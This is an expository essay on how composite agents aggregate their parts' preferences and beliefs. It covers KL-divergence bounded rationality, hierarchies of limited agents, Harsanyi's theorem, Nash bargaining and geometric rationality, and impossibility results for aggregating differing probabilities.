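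Still, KL divergence does not measure how many steps a computation takes. Finding one name in a list of a million takes about 20 comparisons if the list is alphabetical, and about half a million on average if it is unordered. If every name is equally likely by default, the KL divergence is ln 1,000,000, about 13.8, in both cases. KL divergence also grows only with the logarithm of the average number of draws in a search, so a search that averages a million draws has only twice the KL divergence of one that averages a thousand, although it takes a thousand times as long.

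Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, accept that the divergence is a proxy, but argue that an agent must use more of any resource as it processes more information. This is plausible for an agent that always works in the same way, but the two lists show that it can fail when agents use different methods. The search argument gives the divergence a more literal meaning, though only for large sets with no structure to exploit, the case Ortega and colleagues had in mind. Ortega and Braun left to future work how the divergence relates to the time and memory that algorithms need. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) starts from elementary computations, as its title indicates.

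A single β also does not show what kind of limit an agent has. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) compares two chess programs, one that looks up positions in a stored table and one that calculates ahead. More memory improves the first program, and more computing time improves the second. An observer could fit a β to each program's moves, but that value would not show which upgrade would help. Bounded optimality includes the machine's speed and memory in the problem, so it can distinguish the two programs, but it has no simple formula for what either will do.

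### Replacing a group of options with one number

Decision free energy is especially useful for composite agents because it can summarise a group of options. Suppose a manager chooses between two departments, and the chosen department then picks a project. Department G1 has two projects, with utilities 1 and 0, and department G2 has one project, with utility 1. The default gives each department a probability of one half and splits G1's half evenly between its projects. β is 1 throughout.

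One way to calculate the result is to ignore the departments and apply the formula to all three projects.

| Project | Default | Default × exp(utility) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, utility 1 | 0.25 | 0.680 | 0.297 |
| G1, utility 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.109 |
| G2, utility 1 | 0.50 | 1.359 | 0.594 |

The two projects in G1 together have a probability of 0.406, or about 0.41.

The other way is to treat each department as a single option whose utility is its decision free energy. This is 0.62 for G1, as in the earlier two-option example, and 1 for G2. The manager gives G1 a weight of 0.5 × exp(0.62) = 0.930 and G2 a weight of 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.359, so G1 again has a probability of 0.406. G1 then picks its better project 73% of the time, so that project has an overall probability of 0.297, as before.

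This works for any grouping because a group's decision free energy is (1/β) ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(βU) over the group's options under the group's default. Multiplying the free energy by β and taking the exponential gives Z, and multiplying Z by the group's default probability gives the sum of the weights its options would have had separately. More obvious summaries give the wrong probabilities. If the manager used the average utility of G1's projects, 0.5, she would choose G1 with probability 0.38, and if she used the utility of its best project, the probability would be 0.50. Even the utility that G1 can expect to achieve, 0.73, gives 0.43, because it leaves out the penalty for G1's deliberation.

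The result holds only if the default probabilities are consistent with the groups. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the car or the bus, and the bus company paints half of its red buses blue. If she now treats car, red bus and blue bus as three options with equal defaults, the car's share falls from a half to a third. If the two colours instead share the bus's original default probability, the car's share stays at a half. Economists have criticised choice formulas of this type because adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two others. Ortega and Braun reply that a new option may also change the default or β. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory doesn't determine the new default.

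The two routes no longer agree if the levels have different values of β. Suppose G1 has a β of 5 while the manager's stays at 1. G1's decision free energy rises to 0.86, so the manager now chooses it with probability 0.47, and G1 then picks its better project 99.3% of the time. No single β for a choice among all three projects reproduces both numbers. A β of 5 gives the right probabilities within G1 but gives G1 itself a probability of only 0.33. The manager's formula now contains the fifth root of G1's Z, which is not the sum of the separate projects' weights. The levels can still be calculated in turn from the bottom up, but the result is not equivalent to one agent choosing among projects.

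Ortega and Braun show how to translate between values of β by adjusting the utilities. With an even default, an agent with a β of 1 and utilities of 1 and 0 behaves exactly like one with a β of 5 and utilities of about 0.70 and 0.50, and both have the same decision free energy. A theorist can therefore always describe a hierarchy with a single β by changing its members' utilities. An observer also can't tell from choices alone whether someone thought briefly about something that mattered to her or at length about something that hardly mattered.

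Ortega and colleagues use the same nesting for decisions that unfold over time. Each point in a decision tree has its own β, including points where someone else moves. A β close to 0 represents chance, because the probabilities stay near their defaults. A negative β represents an opponent, because the formula then favours the options that are worst for the agent.

### Ten limited agents in a call centre

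An agent with unlimited computation would gain nothing by splitting a decision into levels. Gottwald and Braun use decision free energy to work out how limited agents should divide their work. In their model, the agents observe the state of the world and together choose an action, and the utility depends on the state and the action. Each agent has its own default and a limit on how far its choices may diverge from that default on average. Gottwald and Braun measure this limit in bits, where one bit is enough to tell two equally likely cases apart. Some agents choose actions, while others coordinate by choosing which agent will handle a case.

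Agents specialise because the optimisation also sets their defaults. The best default for an agent is its own average behaviour over the cases it receives. If an agent in a call centre gets only questions about television, its default should consist of answers about television, and it then needs little information about each call to pick a good one. Gottwald and Braun measure specialisation as 1 − H/ln N, where N is the number of options and H is the entropy of the default, a measure of how widely it is spread. The score ranges from 0 for an agent that is equally likely to give any answer to 1 for an agent that always gives the same one. An agent whose default is split evenly among 4 of 24 answers scores 1 − ln 4/ln 24, or 0.56.

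Their call centre receives 24 kinds of call, divided into three topics, each with two subcategories of four kinds. The ideal answer is worth 1, another answer from the same subcategory 0.85, one from the same topic 0.7 and any other 0. A single agent would need about 4.6 bits to answer every call perfectly. The centre has ten agents. The first is limited to 1.6 bits, just about enough to tell the three topics apart, and the other nine to 0.1 bits each.

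Gottwald and Braun calculated the best defaults for a hierarchy with one agent at the top, three in the middle and six at the bottom. The top agent sorted calls by topic, the middle agents sorted them by subcategory, and each bottom agent specialised in four answers, although nobody had assigned these jobs. The middle agents can't have sorted reliably with 0.1 bits, but confusing two subcategories is a much smaller error than confusing two topics. Two other arrangements did considerably worse. In one, only the first agent heard the caller, and the rest relied on what it passed on. In the other, eight agents heard the caller, but the answer came from a final agent who had not.

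The best structure depends on each agent's limits. When Gottwald and Braun cut the first agent to 1 bit and gave the second 0.5 bits, the first agent could no longer identify the topic reliably. In the best arrangement, two coordinators then both heard the call and jointly selected one of eight specialists. In another test, the top agent had only 0.4 bits and the three below it had 2.6 bits each. A strict tree performed poorly because each middle agent could pass calls only to its own two subordinates and could not correct the top agent's mistakes. When every middle agent could pass calls to any of the six specialists, the best solution was to ignore the top agent.

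Gottwald and Braun tested every arrangement with up to three steps and ten agents on twelve utility functions and 148 sets of limits. The arrangement with two coordinators and eight specialists won most often and had the highest average, though several others came close. The six best were all hierarchies with few coordinators and many specialists, in which every agent could observe the world directly. Among the best arrangements, the ranking closely followed how specialised the agents at the bottom were. Adding specialists narrows each one's job but makes the coordinators' job harder. Choosing among eight specialists can take up to 3 bits, which the two coordinators divided between them.

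This is better evidence for specialisation than for hierarchy. The specialists' roles came out of the optimisation, whereas Gottwald and Braun chose which structures to compare. The comparison also gives hierarchies an advantage, since an agent working alone can use only its own capacity while a hierarchy can draw on ten agents. A single agent still did well when it had a much higher limit than the others. Gottwald and Braun acknowledge that most of their tests gave nearly all agents the same limit, which favours structures that spread the work evenly. They also acknowledge that their algorithm can miss the best solution, though they think this hardly affected the averages.

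The model also assumes that hiring another agent or handing over a call uses no resources in itself, although processing a call uses up an agent's capacity. Hyland and colleagues, who want developers to build AI systems out of many narrow agents, concede that coordination and communication overheads can cancel out the efficiency gained from specialisation. Whether they do depends on the task.

Gottwald and Braun's ten agents have different abilities but all serve the call centre's goal, because the calculation works backwards from the quality of the final answer to set each coordinator's utility function. The model doesn't allow for an agent who passes difficult calls to a colleague to protect her own record.

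## Adding up utilities: Harsanyi's theorem and its critics

The ten agents in the call centre share one goal, but the parts of most composites don't. A person's desire to work and desire to rest may conflict, for example, but the person still has to choose how to spend the evening. The standard solution in economics is to multiply each sub-agent's utility by a weight and add up the results. John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He was thinking of societies and their citizens, but the mathematics applies to any whole and its parts. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, suggests uses that range from the EU deciding for its member states to one person weighing up several moral theories.

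### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns all the lotteries over some finite set of outcomes. It has three premises.

1. Each sub-agent's preferences over the lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.
2. The preferences of the whole also satisfy them.
3. Whenever every sub-agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

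The first two premises guarantee that each sub-agent i has a utility function uᵢ and that the whole has a utility function U. Harsanyi's conclusion is that there are constants c₀, c₁, …, cₘ such that, for every outcome x,

U(x) = c₀ + c₁u₁(x) + … + cₘuₘ(x)

The constant c₀ does not affect choices, and the other constants are the weights. Since everyone evaluates the same lotteries, the theorem assumes that the sub-agents agree about all probabilities.

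The three premises don't require the weights to be positive. As Hänni points out, a whole that wants the exact opposite of what its parts want, with U = −(u₁ + u₂), satisfies all three. A stronger version of the third premise excludes this. If the whole finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every sub-agent does, the weights can all be chosen to be zero or more. If the whole must also strictly prefer one lottery to another whenever some sub-agent does and none has the opposite preference, the weights can all be chosen to be positive.

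The weights may still not be unique. If two sub-agents have the same utility function, weights of 1 and 3 give the whole agent the same utility function as weights of 2 and 2. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) states the condition that rules this out. For each sub-agent, there must be a pair of lotteries where it prefers one and all the other sub-agents are indifferent. Harsanyi's proof relied on this condition without stating it.

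### Why the whole has to add

The evening example has just enough outcomes to illustrate the proof. The desire to work assigned 8 to a full evening of work, 6 to a split evening, 0 to a full evening of rest and 1 to reading the news. The desire to rest assigned them 0, 6, 10 and 1. One lottery over these four evenings gives a full evening of work with probability 5/9 and a full evening of rest with probability 4/9. Another gives the split evening with probability 31/45 and the news with probability 14/45. Each lottery is worth 40/9, or about 4.4, to each desire, so the whole must also be indifferent between them.

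This gives one equation that the four numbers in the whole's utility function must satisfy, which leaves three of them free. Every function of the form c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ satisfies the equation, and the formula also has three free constants, so it covers every utility function the whole could have.

We can also see this geometrically. Each lottery over four outcomes is a point in a tetrahedron with the outcomes at its corners. The lotteries that one desire ranks equally form a flat sheet, and all of that desire's sheets are parallel. Its utility function corresponds to an arrow at right angles to them. The two desires' sheets cross in straight lines, and both desires are indifferent between lotteries on the same line. By the third premise, the whole is indifferent between them too, so its sheets must contain these lines. Its arrow is therefore at right angles to the lines, as the two desires'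 arrows are, and any arrow at right angles to the lines is a combination of those two.

Hänni's general proof uses the same idea. He splits U into a weighted sum of the sub-agents' utilities, plus a constant, and a remainder at right angles to all of them. He then starts from the lottery in which all outcomes are equally likely and shifts a little probability in the direction of the remainder. No sub-agent's expected utility changes, but the whole's expected utility rises unless the remainder is zero. The third premise rules out such a rise, so the remainder must be zero.

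Neither argument makes it very intuitive that the whole should add utilities instead of, say, multiplying them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, offer a proof that does. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and a coconut is the worst fruit for both. In one lottery, a coin decides whether both get the fruit they want or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they want, and the other gets a coconut. In both lotteries, Ann has a 50% chance of her apple and Bob has a 50% chance of his strawberry, so the whole must rank the lotteries equally. If two coconuts count as zero, pleasing both is therefore worth exactly as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone. The whole must also be indifferent to whether Ann and Bob are lucky together or only one of them is lucky, as long as each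 has the same chance in both cases.

### Weights need scales

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose the desire to work has weight w and the desire to rest has weight 1 − w. She splits the evening if w is between 0.4 and 0.75, rests all evening if w is lower, and works all evening if it is higher. No positive weights make the news the best option.

But "equal weights" has a definite meaning only once we have fixed the scale of each utility function, because u and 2u express the same preferences, and a weight of 1 on u has the same effect as a weight of ½ on 2u. If we triple the numbers for the desire to rest, for example, the split evening wins only when w is between 0.67 and 0.9, so equal weights no longer select it.

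This problem comes from the units of utility, not the zero points, because a choice depends only on differences in utility. Narens and Skyrms describe a couple, Adam and Eve, who compare what he would lose by washing with what she would gain by not washing. Moving either zero point leaves both differences unchanged, but changing the units can make either difference as large as we like. Even perfect knowledge of each other's preferences wouldn't help Adam and Eve, because the preferences contain no information about units.

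Amartya Sen objected that a sum of utilities need not be a sum of well-being, even when the utilities are on agreed scales. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.5, but if one has ten units and the other has none, the total is 3.2, though total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection and conclude that, under the theorem's premises plus impartiality between people, the right attitude to inequality depends on the right attitude to risk. If it is better for a person to have five units for certain than to toss a coin for ten or nothing, it is also better to give two people five units each than to give one ten and the other nothing. Sen's objection matters a lot for ethics, but less for a model of a composite agent, which only has to get the agent's choices right.

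### Two ways to fix the scales

Range normalisation rescales each sub-agent's utilities so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1. Variance normalisation divides each sub-agent's utilities by their standard deviation, so that their variance, the average squared distance from their mean, is 1.

The two can disagree. Suppose a firm must choose one of ten projects. Its lawyers care only about whether a project might lead to a lawsuit, so they assign 1 to the five safe projects and 0 to the five risky ones. Its designers assign 10 to their favourite, which is risky, 0 to one they hate, and 5 to the other eight. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 for the lawyers and about 2.24 for the designers.

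| Project | Lawyers | Designers | Sum after range normalisation | Sum after variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe one that the designers rate 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 2.24 = 4.24 |
| The designers' favourite | 0 | 10 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 4.47 = 4.47 |

The firm picks a safe project under range normalisation and the designers' favourite under variance normalisation. Range normalisation gives the lawyers a lot of influence because they rate every safe project as the best and every risky one as the worst, while the designers rate few projects near either end of their scale.

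*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for variance normalisation because each party should have an equal say. It mostly discusses a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, so the theories act as the sub-agents. In one example, Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony on the second, so under it she should tell the truth and let her family die. The paper reasonably treats this as a strong objection to range normalisation.

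Variance normalisation has a different problem, because it needs a probability for each option that might come up. If Sophie rescales for each decision using only the options in front of her, she may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which exposes her to a money pump. The paper shows that every method in this family has the same problem. It recommends calculating the variance over all the decisions she might ever face, but notes that this would be much harder in practice.

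Karni and Weymark defend range normalisation with an axiom about conflicts between two people. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by finding, for each lottery, an equally good gamble between that person's best and worst outcomes, then comparing the two gambles' chances of the best outcome. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the axiom requires the group to be indifferent too. Together with a strong version of Harsanyi's premises, this gives everyone the same weight on the 0–1 scale. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this way of comparing people is a normative judgement, and that it treats everyone as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. Any normalisation requires such a judgement, because preferences alone do not determine which normalisation to use.

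### Alice, Bob and a cake

Even when agents agree on scales and weights, adding their utilities can produce a strange agent. In Richard Ngo's example, Alice and Bob are expected-utility maximisers whose utilities are linear in how much cake they get. They want to merge into one agent that will divide a cake between them. If Alice gets a share a, Bob gets 1 − a. With weight w on Alice's utility and 1 − w on Bob's, the merged agent's utility is wa + (1 − w)(1 − a) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)a.

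If w is more than ½, the utility rises with a, so Alice gets the whole cake. If w is less than ½, Bob gets all of it. If w is ½, the agent is indifferent between all divisions, and one extra crumb could lead it to give everything to either of them. Alice and Bob might want their joint agent to value a fair division, but no choice of weights can express that. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) raise a similar concern about applied economics in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, arguing that Harsanyi's form of utilitarianism may overlook who gets what.

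Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. This is also why Kosoy's two coin-flippers had no collective intent. Ngo adds that whoever lost the toss would have a strong incentive to back out.

The economist Peter Diamond published this objection to Harsanyi in 1967, using an indivisible good. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* uses the example of a kidney that two people need equally. Giving it to either person produces a total utility of 1, and tossing a coin for it produces the same expected total, ½ + ½ = 1. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

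Diamond objects to the independence axiom only as applied to the preferences of the whole. Suppose the whole is indifferent between giving the kidney to Alice and giving it to Bob. Independence requires it to remain indifferent if we mix each option, half and half, with giving the kidney to Alice. The first mixture gives Alice the kidney for certain, and the second is a fair coin toss between Alice and Bob. A whole that prefers the toss violates independence, even though Alice and Bob each satisfy all four axioms.

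Courts have taken the preference for lotteries seriously. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite the judge at his trial, who thought the crew should have drawn lots. One of the judge's reasons was to prevent "partiality and oppression". This is a separate argument from fairness, because it rests on a lottery being harder for a selfish or prejudiced decision-maker to abuse.

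Harsanyi replied that a natural lottery already distributes talents and good fortune, and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal answered that their view recommends a coin toss only when the whole is indifferent between the options. If the natural lottery has already given everyone a fair chance, the whole may no longer be indifferent, and a second lottery could make things worse.

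### Multiplying gains

The main alternative to adding utilities is John Nash's bargaining solution, which multiplies the parties' gains. A party's gain is its expected utility minus its fallback, the utility it would get without an agreement. The parties choose the lottery with the largest product of gains among those that leave nobody below their fallback.

Suppose Alice and Bob get no cake if they fail to agree.

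| Option | Alice's expected share | Bob's expected share | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin for the whole cake | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ |
| Half each | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¼ |

The product a(1 − a) is largest when a is ½, so without a lottery they divide the cake evenly. A merged agent that maximises the product also prefers the fair coin to either extreme. This preference violates independence for the reason Diamond gave, which is that the two extremes are equally good but a mixture of them is better.

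Multiplication also solves the problem of units, because tripling Bob's utilities triples every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the evening example, if failure to agree means she reads the news, the split evening gives each desire a gain of 5, for a product of 25. If we triple the numbers for the desire to rest, the product is 75 and the split evening still ranks first. To give the parties unequal influence, we can raise each gain to the power of its weight. If Alice has a weight of w and Bob has 1 − w, Alice gets a share w of the cake. With a sum, changing the weights can only move the whole cake from one person to the other.

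Scott Garrabrant builds a wider theory, geometric rationality, on this idea. A geometrically rational agent ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric mean of its sub-agents' expected utilities. It calculates each sub-agent's expected utility before multiplying. If it multiplied the utilities within each outcome and then took the average, the coin toss for the cake would score 0, because one person gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

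Garrabrant's main example is a married couple. Suppose Bob assigns 2 to living in Atlanta, 5 to Boston and 20 to California, while Alice assigns 7 to Atlanta and 5 to each of the others. If California is not an option, the product of their utilities is 25 for Boston and 14 for Atlanta, so they choose Boston. Suppose instead that Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, and they will go if he gets it. If they plan on Boston otherwise, Bob expects 17 and Alice 5, for a product of 85. If they plan on Atlanta otherwise, Bob expects 16.4 and Alice 5.4, for a product of about 89. The 80% chance of California has reversed their preference between the other two cities, which violates independence. Because Bob is already likely to do very well, they choose the city Alice prefers if the offer doesn't come.

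If the offer doesn't come, someone might try to exploit this by inviting the couple to pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant answers that the couple would refuse, because they still count the chance that Bob had. *unpacking geometric rationality* calls this "wisdom", but notes the drawback that the agent has to remember which plan it is carrying out instead of treating each decision on its own.

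A similar problem arises in Diamond's example. If tossing a coin for the kidney is better than giving it to Alice, then after Alice wins, it seems that the whole should toss again, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal reply that the winner and the loser no longer have equal claims. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and two units of money, where a person's first unit is worth 2 and their second 1. Under the product rule, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so each expects 7. After the toss, a whole that forgot it would give all the money to the loser, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. A whole that multiplies the two people's averages over both results of the toss keeps to the plan.

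Epstein and Segal also show that there are many rules between adding and multiplying. They keep a strong Pareto condition and continuity but replace independence with two other conditions. The first is weaker than independence. If the whole finds two lotteries equally good, then a mixture with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔ must be as good as one with ⅔ and ⅓, and likewise for any other pair of probabilities. The second contradicts independence. If at least two people disagree about which of two equally good lotteries is better for them, an even mixture must be better than both. Under these conditions, the whole maximises a quadratic function of the expected utilities. For two people with positive utilities, one family of such functions is λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with λ at least 0 and less than 1. When λ is 0, this ranks lotteries exactly as the product does, and as λ approaches 1, its ranking approaches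 that of the sum. In the kidney example, giving the kidney to one person scores λ and tossing a coin scores (1 + λ)/2, which is higher for every λ in this range.

The product rule's result depends heavily on the fallbacks. If Alice could take 40% of the cake without Bob's agreement, the product would be (a − 0.4)(1 − a), and she would get 70%. The solution is only as fair as the fallbacks. With more than two parties, a party's fallback is also unclear, since the others might go on cooperating without it. *Unpacking geometric rationality* assumes that everyone acts alone unless all agree.

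Weighted sums suit agents nested inside agents better than products do. If each department of a firm maximises a weighted sum of its employees' utilities, and the firm maximises a weighted sum of its departments' utilities, then the firm also maximises a weighted sum of its employees' utilities. The parts and the whole are all expected-utility maximisers, which meets Kulveit's first demand. A group that maximises a product has no utility function of the usual kind. When two such groups bargain, each subtracts its own fallback from its product, so the outcome generally differs from a single bargain among all the members.

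### What defenders of the sum reply

The most important reply is that a merger should be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no Pareto improvement on it is possible. This requirement leads back to weighted sums. We can plot every option as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. Because lotteries are available, the points fill a region with no dents. At any Pareto-optimal point, we can therefore draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The line's slope determines weights for which all points on the line have the same weighted sum and no point in the region has a higher one. Diffractor stresses in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that we can thus work out each party's weight from the outcome alone.

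Nash's solution therefore also maximises a weighted sum, with each party's weight equal to 1 divided by its gain. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* accordingly classes Nash bargaining as a normalisation in which one party's scale depends on the utilities of the others. In the couple's choice between Boston and Atlanta, Alice and Bob each get 5 from Boston, so they have equal weights. Once California is a possibility, Alice's weight is about three times Bob's. If the couple fix these weights when they make their plan, they can act as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser from then on. They will choose California if Bob gets the offer and Atlanta if he doesn't, and refuse to pay for Boston. To do this, they need to remember only the weights.

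This greatly narrows the disagreement. Parties who can foresee every decision and bargain over a complete plan lose almost nothing by maximising a weighted sum. The exceptions are ties, such as the cake and the kidney, where they would have to toss a coin before merging. Ngo answers that real parties can't foresee every decision. They also may be unable to build the merged agent without giving one of them control over the other, and they can't be sure that everyone has reported their utilities honestly. These are good reasons to doubt that actual coalitions maximise a weighted sum, but they don't show that an ideal coalition shouldn't.

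Defenders also blame the problem in the cake example on its linear utilities. If utility is instead the square root of one's share, an equally weighted sum is 1.41 for an even split and 1 if one person gets the whole cake. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and the other person's is 0.4, the sum is highest when Alice gets 69% of the cake. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about what goals to give a powerful AI, argues that intuitions about sharing goods are unreliable when applied to utility, which already takes diminishing returns into account. This reply works well for cake and money but not for Diamond's kidney, which can't be divided.

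Even with linear utilities, both people may expect more cake from a merged agent that gives it all to one of them. Suppose a kitchen can make either twelve cakes for one person or ten for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who can get twelve. If the agent always serves that person, each expects six cakes. If it always divides the ingredients equally, each expects only 5.5. Ngo considers an agent with no preference about who gets the cake dangerously easy to sway, but this lack of preference is what lets it serve whoever can get more. Ngo worries about what happens afterwards, when the person who got nothing has to keep to the agreement.

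Finally, defenders say that fairness can be part of the outcome. "Alice gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Alice gets the kidney because an official likes her" are different outcomes, so a whole can assign them different utilities and still satisfy independence. But if Alice and Bob care only about who gets the kidney, both are indifferent between these outcomes, and Harsanyi's third premise requires the whole to be indifferent too. The reply therefore preserves the weighted sum only if the sub-agents value fair procedures. If only the whole values them, it may still have a utility function, but that function won't be a weighted sum of the sub-agents' utilities. Hänni thinks human minds probably have some preferences of this kind, which they do not hold on behalf of any sub-agent. Including fairness in the outcome also weakens the theory's predictions, since almost any pattern of choices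 satisfies independence if every detail of an option's history can count as part of the outcome.

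## Sub-agents who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all the sub-agents agree about probabilities, but they often don't. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) remark in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get them. If a composite averages its sub-agents' probabilities as well as their utilities, as seems natural, it will sometimes reject an option that all of them prefer.

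### Two tickets on the weather

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. A ticket gives Alice 10 units of utility if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Alice is indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed 9 units, and Bob is indifferent because neither affects him. If the composite must be indifferent whenever both of them are, it must also value the ticket at 9 units for Alice. So if it gives her utility any weight, it must believe that the chance of rain is 90%.

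Another ticket gives Bob 10 units if it rains and makes no difference to Alice. Bob values it at 1 unit, so a composite that gives Bob any weight must believe the chance of rain is 10%. It can't believe both probabilities, so either Alice or Bob has no weight.

A composite that averages Alice's and Bob's beliefs puts the chance of rain at 50% and values Alice's ticket at 5 units. If it gives her preferences any weight, it would replace the ticket with 6 units for certain, although she prefers the ticket and Bob doesn't care.

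Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They imposed four conditions on procedures for groups that maximise expected utility.

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all the members have the same beliefs, the group has them too.
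- The group's decisions are Pareto-optimal.

The only procedures that meet all four take the group's beliefs from a single member, whom economists call a dictator.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, did not need to separate beliefs from values. He took one group with fixed beliefs and utilities, and assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, the counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's for agents who use their own probabilities rather than known ones. Under weak forms of unanimity, the group must copy one member's probabilities or one member's utility function. The strong form also requires the group to prefer an option whenever some member does and nobody objects, and no group preference can meet all these requirements. The ticket example shows why, since the strong form rules out giving either Alice or Bob a weight of zero.

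Mongin's proof also requires the members' beliefs and utilities to be sufficiently different. If Alice and Bob wanted exactly the same things, the composite could average their probabilities without overruling a preference they shared. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, point out that the theorem casts doubt on how economists use the Pareto principle to evaluate financial markets.

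Using ranges of probabilities instead of single ones helps only a little. Suppose each member has a range and finds one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in that range. According to earlier work that Nakamura (2025) surveys in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, the composite's range must then lie inside the range of every member with a positive weight. If Alice's range for rain is 40% to 90% and Bob's is 10% to 60%, the composite can use 40% to 60%. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one member must get no weight. Nakamura shows that when members find some probabilities more plausible than others, there must be a probability that all of them find most plausible. Otherwise, at least one member gets no weight, even if the ranges overlap.

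### Agreeing for opposite reasons

These theorems are less troubling if a composite need not respect every unanimous preference. Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen considering a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1. This is better than not fighting, so both want to fight.

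The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5. With equal weights the total is −4 whoever wins, so no belief about who is the better shot could make the duel worthwhile. Even if one man were certain to win, the composite would have to give him more than five sixths of the weight for the duel to count as an improvement.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. His example is a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to their rich neighbour. Some hate their way of life as backward and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that only the reasons behind a preference, not the preference itself, can give an outsider reason to act, and here those reasons conflict. The agreement therefore doesn't settle whether the bridge should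 be built, but Mongin doesn't conclude that it's a bad idea, just as Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that the duel shouldn't happen.

Such cases are common. Mongin shows that if two people satisfy Savage's axioms, have different probabilities, and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, then there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the composite to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome of the options. They prove that this holds exactly when the composite's utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also determines what the composite believes when its members disagree. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50%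 likely. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the composite must be indifferent too, and therefore also considers the event 50% likely. The rest of the proof extends this argument to all other events.

With equal weights, the composite gives each gentleman a 50% chance of winning and rejects the duel. But it can also overrule Alice about her own ticket, even though Bob has no stake in it. This seems a real drawback of the remedy, since the objection to the duel was that the two men's interests conflict, and Alice's and Bob's do not.

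Dietrich (2021) argues in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that the restriction is still too weak. Suppose everyone is confident that Brexit harms the British economy. Some think government advisers predicted this and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The members agree about the economy, so the condition applies, but their agreement rests on conflicting beliefs about the advisers. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians both consider every probability from 20% to 80% plausible, yet their agreement on a policy still rests on differences in both taste and belief.

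Dietrich also objects that averaged beliefs respond badly to evidence. In his version of the duel, one man doesn't mind dying, and both learn that this man's weapon is no better than his opponent's. The duel is worth −0.19 to the composite if it averages their new probabilities, but 0.08 if it updates its own earlier probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. So a composite that averages the new probabilities refuses a duel it would accept if it updated its own earlier ones. Dietrich avoids this by multiplying the members' probabilities instead of averaging them.

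### Letting the evidence shift the weights

A composite can act without a single set of beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. Before switching it on, they choose a policy, which specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. Each party judges policies by its own beliefs, and they want a Pareto-optimal one.

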